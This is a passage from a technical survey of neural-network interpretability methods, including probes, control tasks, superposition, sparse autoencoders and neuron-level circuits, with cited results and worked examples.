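| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
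| DeiT (trained on labels) | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The pretrained transformers lie between the two extremes of the simulation. Positions account for far more of the variance in them than in untrained transformers, but most of the variance is unrelated to the positions. That is reasonable for a general-purpose encoder, which also has to represent color, texture and much else. The larger DINOv3 models gave slightly better probes than the smaller ones, while positions accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' variance.

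Pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling on 20,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, while untrained models reached 7% to 11%. The results were less consistent on three collections of simple synthetic images. On one, dSprites, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained one had 0.09. Each dSprites image shows a single shape on a plain background, so the shape's position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and a network that barely transforms its input scores well.

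Raw pixels are a problem for the test even on the scenes with people and animals. The images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, had a forward R² of 0.995 and reached 42% of the ceiling, more than any transformer in the table. A high reverse score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The transfer test has exceptions too, since the untrained CLIP did almost as well as the pretrained one, and the untrained ResNet-50 did better than its pretrained version.

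Low scores are also ambiguous. As Kutluozen and colleagues point out, their tests are linear, so a property that the network encodes faithfully along a curved surface scores low. For example, a network might represent the direction θ that an object faces as a point on a circle, with the features cos θ and sin θ. These features encode only θ, but if θ is spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees, the reverse R² is only 0.30, because a straight line fits a circle badly. Properties stored in directions with little variance also score low, even if the network depends on them.

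### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes of language models by using a control task with no linguistic content. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it as the correct answer wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its answer. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

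They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified the real part of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random one with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random one. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its success was much weaker evidence about ELMo. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4 points.

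*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized control tasks because they always give a word like "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best strategy in a control task is therefore pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels using the features. This measure reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as the final accuracy, and its results depended less on the probe's settings.

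Control tasks are still in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the features encode the property. But a control task keeps the network fixed and changes the labels, so it can only show how much the probe memorizes, not whether the network learned the information or merely passed it on from the input.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that this distinction matters. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Yet a probe on one of the networks identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which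 had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the same kind of probe dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%.

### Removing the decoded information

One way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property from the features and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe, projected the feature vectors to remove the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer.

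For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which it normally got right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
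| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the start and end of phrases easily, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 destroys nearly everything. The evidence for part of speech is much better, because accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the researchers gave the fine part-of-speech tags back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer.

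Phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in BERT, because the test covered only the last step and earlier layers could already have used them. When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

Removing a property from a network's features can leave some of the property behind or damage other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses "completeness" for how fully the property is removed and "selectivity" for how well other information is preserved. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. The 2024 paper measures both by training separate probes on the altered features.

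Another approach is to replace part of a feature vector with the corresponding part from a different input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. So a weak probe doesn't show that a token is unimportant.

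### Accurate probes along unused directions

Even if a network uses a property, a probe may find a direction that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, traced this to the way people fit probes. If the features are split into their principal components, the weight that a linear regression gives to one component is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the property, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10. The probe's direction then points almost entirely along the second component, even though that component may be little more than noise. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24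 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues used the birth years of 8,000 people to test whether Llama-2-7B relies on the direction a probe finds. They took the vector for a person born in, say, the 1920s and replaced its component along the probe's direction with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model relies on this direction, its prediction should move toward the 1980s. With an unpenalized probe, the average squared error, in decades, was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitable penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to change the output. The penalized probe was less accurate than the unpenalized one at reading the birth year from the examples used to fit it.

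Testing the probes on new examples would have revealed the problem with the unpenalized probe in Llama, but not in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In the small transformer, the unpenalized probe's error on new examples was only about a tenth of the penalized probe's, yet moving the features along its directions had almost no effect on the output. The right penalty therefore depends on what the probe is for. The researchers chose theirs by its effect in the interventions, so accuracy alone did not identify the useful direction. Even the best direction in Llama left about half of the error.

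The birth-year direction also shows that a property can influence the output even when it accounts for little of the variance in the representation. The variance along that direction was 3.83, compared with 25,570 along the largest principal component.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. With thousands of measurements, some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

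*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Its opening example used a BERT with entirely random weights to analyze 300 film reviews. Many principal components correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The paper cites similar findings for other methods, including sparse autoencoders.

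A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. A more fundamental problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In its example, two hidden units, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If B is switched off, A alone still produces the right output, and vice versa. "The network works through A", "it works through B" and "it works through both" all pass this test, and preferring the simplest explanation can't decide between A and B.

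More informative experiments can sometimes settle which explanation is correct. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the explanation that both do. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) had already asked, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, whether methods for explaining networks guarantee a unique answer.

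The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state what they want to explain, report the uncertainty, and list all the explanations that fit if there are several. They should also compare the result with what the same method finds in randomized networks. For B such networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

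With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomized networks each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results didn't differ significantly from those on the randomized versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly only at the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomized blocks lowered this to 0.38, while probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the randomized ones.

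This test measures what training added, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. Many words reveal their part of speech by themselves, and a random layer preserves much of what its input contains. The paper also suggests a comparison with randomly rotated features. Rotation makes no difference to a linear probe, so this comparison is informative only for claims about particular directions, such as single neurons.

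### What a controlled probe can establish

A probe's accuracy on properly separated test data is enough for someone who only wants to reuse the features. For example, a classifier that uses a language model's features to detect harmful requests can work even if the model doesn't use the same information.

A probe can also show that training made a property easier to read, provided that the comparison with the untrained network is fair. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same penalty for both versions of DINOv3 and got a forward R² of 0.88 for the pretrained model and 0.33 for the untrained one. The penalty affected the untrained features more strongly because they have much less variance. Choosing the penalty separately for each model raised the untrained score to 0.66 and the pretrained score only to 0.91. This removed more than half of the apparent benefit of training, but the small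 animals were still clearly harder to locate from the untrained features.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, a more flexible one can give a better estimate of whether the information is present at all. But the more flexible probe needs a control task because it can also memorize more. Anyone who wants to change a model's behavior by moving its features along a probe's direction has to test the effect on the output, because the birth-year experiment showed that moving them along the most accurate probe's direction may not change it.

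## Why single neurons can be hard to read

A probe looks for a chosen property, such as part of speech, in a feature vector. Reading a neuron instead means starting with the neuron and trying to work out which property of the input makes it active. In the exclusive-or network, this requires checking only four inputs. In a language model, a neuron may be active on a tiny fraction of billions of tokens, so people have to rely on samples and summaries, which can mislead.

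### Three ways to inspect a neuron

The most common way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on a large dataset, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or twenty. If those inputs share a pattern, researchers use it to describe the neuron. But inputs that activate the neuron more weakly may not fit that description, as with the "left" and "right" neuron in the SoLU model.

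Another method constructs an input instead of searching for one. It starts with random noise and repeatedly changes it to raise the neuron's activation, using gradients as in training but keeping the weights fixed. This suits images better than text, because a word can't change by a small amount. The result may also look nothing like real data. Both hidden neurons in the exclusive-or network have the weights (1, 1), so once both are active, the method pushes both input values upward, far past 1, whichever neuron it targets. The inputs constructed for the two neurons would look the same, although h₁ responds to a single 1 and h₂ only to two.

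The third method uses a language model to describe a neuron from examples that activate it. A second model then predicts, from the description alone, which new passages activate the neuron, and the description is scored by how often those predictions are correct. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) argues that relying on a second model's predictions makes the explanation a black box again.

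The scores can also reward descriptions that are too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covers every active case. It wrongly predicts a response to phrases like "bus stop", but a test rarely includes them. If one in 1,000 inactive passages contains "stop", a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none.

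### A meaning that changes with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, sorted sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each list suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

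The researchers then asked people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, so the neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

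Two facts explain most of this. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often neighbors with a shared topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the feature space, so each has different sentences at its edge. Some directions were consistently related to particular words. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets.

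These "neurons" were entries of BERT's residual stream, which has no privileged basis, rather than hidden units of a feedforward layer. The comparison with random directions may therefore not apply to feedforward neurons, but the warning about relying on one dataset does. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word may avoid the problem, because their effect on the output is the same in every context.

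### Cat faces and car fronts

Work on image classifiers had already found neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a problem that better datasets would not solve. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The standard example became a neuron in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, these early cases were the main reason to doubt that neurons were the right units to study, but researchers reinterpreted some of them in 2026.

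Language models seem to have many neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active reveals little about the input. The network can still use it, because the next layer combines its output with that of other neurons that respond to different mixtures.

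### Superposition in a small model

The most influential explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A "feature" here is a property of the input, such as being in French, which the network represents as a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network that compresses a list of n features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

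h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

With three features and two dimensions, the features can point 120 degrees apart. The columns of W are then (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. With b = 0, the network gives:

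| Active features x | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, ReLU restores it exactly by removing the negative interference with the other two. When two are active, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely.

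Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could give two features their own axes and ignore the third. Its best guess for the third is then always p, with an average squared error of p(1 − p). In the triangle, two active features produce an error of 0.5 and three produce an error of 3, so the average is

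3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Probability p | Error if one feature is ignored | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

For rare features, the error from ignoring one shrinks in proportion to p, while the error from overlap shrinks roughly in proportion to p². At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller than the error from ignoring a feature. Most words, names and topics are rare in ordinary text, so a language model could benefit from letting their representations overlap. Without ReLU, the overlap would cause errors even when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most important.

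The two axes in the triangle are

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

Someone who read only the strongest positive examples would conclude that h₁ detects the first feature and h₂ the second, and would miss the third feature, which makes both negative. Because this hidden layer has no activation function, rotating the triangle by 60 degrees doesn't change the output. But h₁ then becomes 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and responds equally to the first and third features, much like the neuron for cats and cars.

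Elhage and colleagues also tested a version with ReLU in the hidden layer, which gives it true neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one of them. As features became rarer, more neurons responded to several, and the same network could contain both kinds. Interference was also more likely between features that rarely occurred together. That would fit cat faces and car fronts, which seldom appear in the same place. But the researchers said it was very unclear which of these results would hold in real networks.

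Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron responds to one context, the model can predict the next word exactly in that context but has to guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training would therefore favor the polysemantic neuron, even though a model with one neuron can't have overlapping directions.

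### Early evidence from language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use only a small number of neurons, k. If a probe with k = 1 detects a property well, a single neuron may represent that property.

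Researchers looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. They found many, but these neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. As superposition predicts, no single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the sum of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else, because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron.

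The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to have one meaning, such as one for French text. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Another neuron was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go.

Gurnee and colleagues warned that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, since it may also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random other text very well, but more than half of its activations were on section headings. A probe that needs several neurons to detect a feature doesn't prove superposition, because a probe for athletes, for example, might combine one easily read neuron for each sport.

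### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores many rare features as overlapping directions, one could try to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this from a model's feature vectors, while the model stays frozen. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than the vector has dimensions. Researchers call the dictionary entries features or latents.

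1. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is present in the feature vector x: z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of entries: x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.
3. Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the biases to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, favors using few entries, and λ sets its strength. The entries have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making z smaller and the entries longer.

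The triangle shows why the penalty helps. When only the second feature is active, the vector is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing that direction can represent the vector with a single entry at z = 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with entries along the positive and negative axes needs 0.5 of one entry and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Training therefore pushes entries toward directions that often occur on their own.

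The penalty also makes activations too small. If the correct value is 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Gao and colleagues avoided this with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so training only needs to minimize the reconstruction error.

### What the dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 entries, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this entry was active and 98% of those on which it was highly active. No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, only one example across all 512 neurons was in Arabic script.

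Removing the entry from the activations made Arabic text harder for the model to predict, and setting it to a high value made the model produce Arabic text. These effects are stronger evidence than the examples alone, because the sparse autoencoder was trained without information about the model's output. A dictionary from a second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a very similar entry, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two activations.

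To compare typical dictionary entries with neurons, one of the researchers scored 162 of them for readability without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons. A score above 8 meant quite readable, and 0 meant the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis.

Other researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens.

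### Lost performance

Researchers can check how much a dictionary misses by replacing a model's feature vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicts text. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 entries recovered 79% of the reduction in loss that the feedforward layer provides, and the best large one recovered 94.5%. For GPT-4, the figure was 98.2%, but its predictions with the reconstructions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

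The two figures for GPT-4 are compatible because the percentage compares the damage with the effect of replacing the vectors with zeros, which ruins the model. A discussion in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives an example in which the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. The dictionary then recovers 10/11, or 91%, of the difference, although a language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Bushnaq guesses that most sparse autoencoders reduce a model to the level of one trained with 1% to 10% of its compute, or even less. Using them at several layers at once could increase the damage.

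One reply in the discussion was that a dictionary can help people understand a model even if its reconstruction is imperfect, so people should judge it by what it helps them do. A useless dictionary, such as the original neurons, can also achieve perfect reconstruction. But the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct matters to anyone who wants to rule something out, because the model may represent deception there even when no entry for deception is active.

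### Dictionaries that vary between runs

If a model had one true list of features, sparse autoencoders trained on it repeatedly should find the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each entry in one autoencoder's dictionary with an entry in the other's, and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

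By this standard, two dictionaries with about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in no other. Many of these were easy to describe, so any single dictionary probably misses readable features. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than those using TopK. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap.

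More training data helps sparse autoencoder dictionaries match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. After training on 5 million tokens, 2% of the entries matched closely, and after 50 million, 29% did. Data alone can't guarantee a match, though. Their proof that dictionaries converge assumes that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, and that training finds it.

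Ghosh and colleagues also describe two results that make the instability less worrying. Lan and colleagues found that different dictionaries cover similar spaces even when their individual entries differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall into small groups of dimensions that do recur between runs. Two dictionaries may therefore divide the same plane along different pairs of directions. These results support the dictionary as a whole, but people read individual entries, and the results don't establish what an unstable entry means.

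Bushnaq questioned whether a single dictionary exists. Suppose a model stores 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, while others use the size of any object, including a house. The vector for an elephant can be written as one "elephant" feature or as the sum of its attributes, but adding both would count everything twice. A dictionary of animals makes the parts that use size look complicated, and a dictionary of attributes does the same to the parts that look up elephants. Another participant replied that the attributes are the real units, because nothing in this example can represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that this wouldn't make the parts that look up elephants any easier to understand.

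### Similar scores on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated those features. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

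The tests of probes showed that random layers preserve much of their input. An entry from a random network may therefore respond only to the word "nature", which makes it easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, entries responded to more varied tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, but the scores did not reflect this.

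Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model by shuffling its weights. In the shuffled model, they could interpret the entries for single tokens but few others. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of small models, so the two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Because large random models also score highly, a good average score isn't evidence of learned features. But this doesn't show that the Arabic entry was an illusion, since that entry affected the output.

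In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Descriptions of this dictionary's entries scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted dictionary, and the two did about equally well at changing single facts in the model's output.

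That restriction still leaves each entry a lot of freedom. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but an entry that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction. Versions with completely fixed random parts did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance in the feature vectors, compared with 85% for the unrestricted version, and scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.73 at changing facts. But when a probe had to detect a concept from a single entry, a dictionary of fixed random directions matched the unrestricted one at 70% accuracy. With more than 70,000 entries, some will fit a concept by chance.

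Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much rarer than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. This is a serious limitation because rare features are the most likely to be in superposition and therefore the hardest to find in single neurons.

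### How researchers use the method now

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues still described the method as widely used, and they recommended checking that an entry reappears in other runs before drawing conclusions from it. They also found that more training data made the entries more reproducible but didn't consistently improve the scores of automated descriptions.

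Some defenders of sparse autoencoders now recommend them for a narrower purpose. A 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommends in its title using them to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Even an incomplete and unstable dictionary can suggest an unknown concept to test, whereas researchers can study a known concept by collecting labeled examples and training a probe. Simpler methods may also help discover unknown concepts. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that k-means clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance in a model's activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. StefanHex regarded this as evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders.

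Even with a good dictionary of features, we would still need to explain the connections between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model. In the triangle example, each −0.5 in WᵀW looks like one feature suppressing another, but it exists only because three features share two dimensions.

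## The case that neurons are readable and the objections to it

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2026, several groups re-examined single neurons and found them more readable than most researchers had assumed. They studied the hidden units of the feedforward layers, which have a privileged basis, in language models with gated neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

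A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) tested whether circuits need more parts when the parts are neurons instead of sparse-autoencoder features. Their main task was verb agreement. After "The parents", the language model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and harder examples put other nouns between the subject and the verb. The researchers measured this preference, m, as the model's pre-softmax score for the correct verb form minus its pre-softmax score for the wrong one.

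To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone and set every other neuron to its average activation over the dataset:

Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the preference that remains when every neuron is set to its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the rest unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron at its average and 3.8 with only the circuit running. The faithfulness is then 0.95. If the preference is still 2 when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, the completeness is 0.5, which means that the circuit leaves out other neurons that can produce part of the preference.

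Testing every possible circuit would take far too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's contribution and kept the neurons with the highest values. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence ("The parent") to its value on the real one, and averages the gradient of m along the way. This took 10 backward passes. A newer method, RelP, takes only one:

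contribution = (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

v and v′ are the neuron's activations on the two sentences. RelP computes the gradient as if parts of the network were constant, including the attention weights and the amount by which normalization divides each vector. It also treats Swish, which is z times the sigmoid of z, as multiplication by a fixed number. For z = −2, Swish gives −0.24. Its true slope there is −0.09, so multiplying the slope by z gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Fixing the sigmoid at 0.12 gives 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24, the correct value. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient so that it doesn't credit both numbers with the whole product.

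With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on both measures and about as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the feedforward layer, which has no privileged basis. Circuits built from the entries of that output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations.

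A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so the researchers also examined what the neurons do. They gave a chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing five of the six groups altered the top answer as their labels suggested. Across the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

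These interventions are better evidence than descriptions alone, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cats, cars and recursive generalization

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early examples that convinced people neurons were hard to read. In October 2026, he argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread those examples.

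The best-known example was the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

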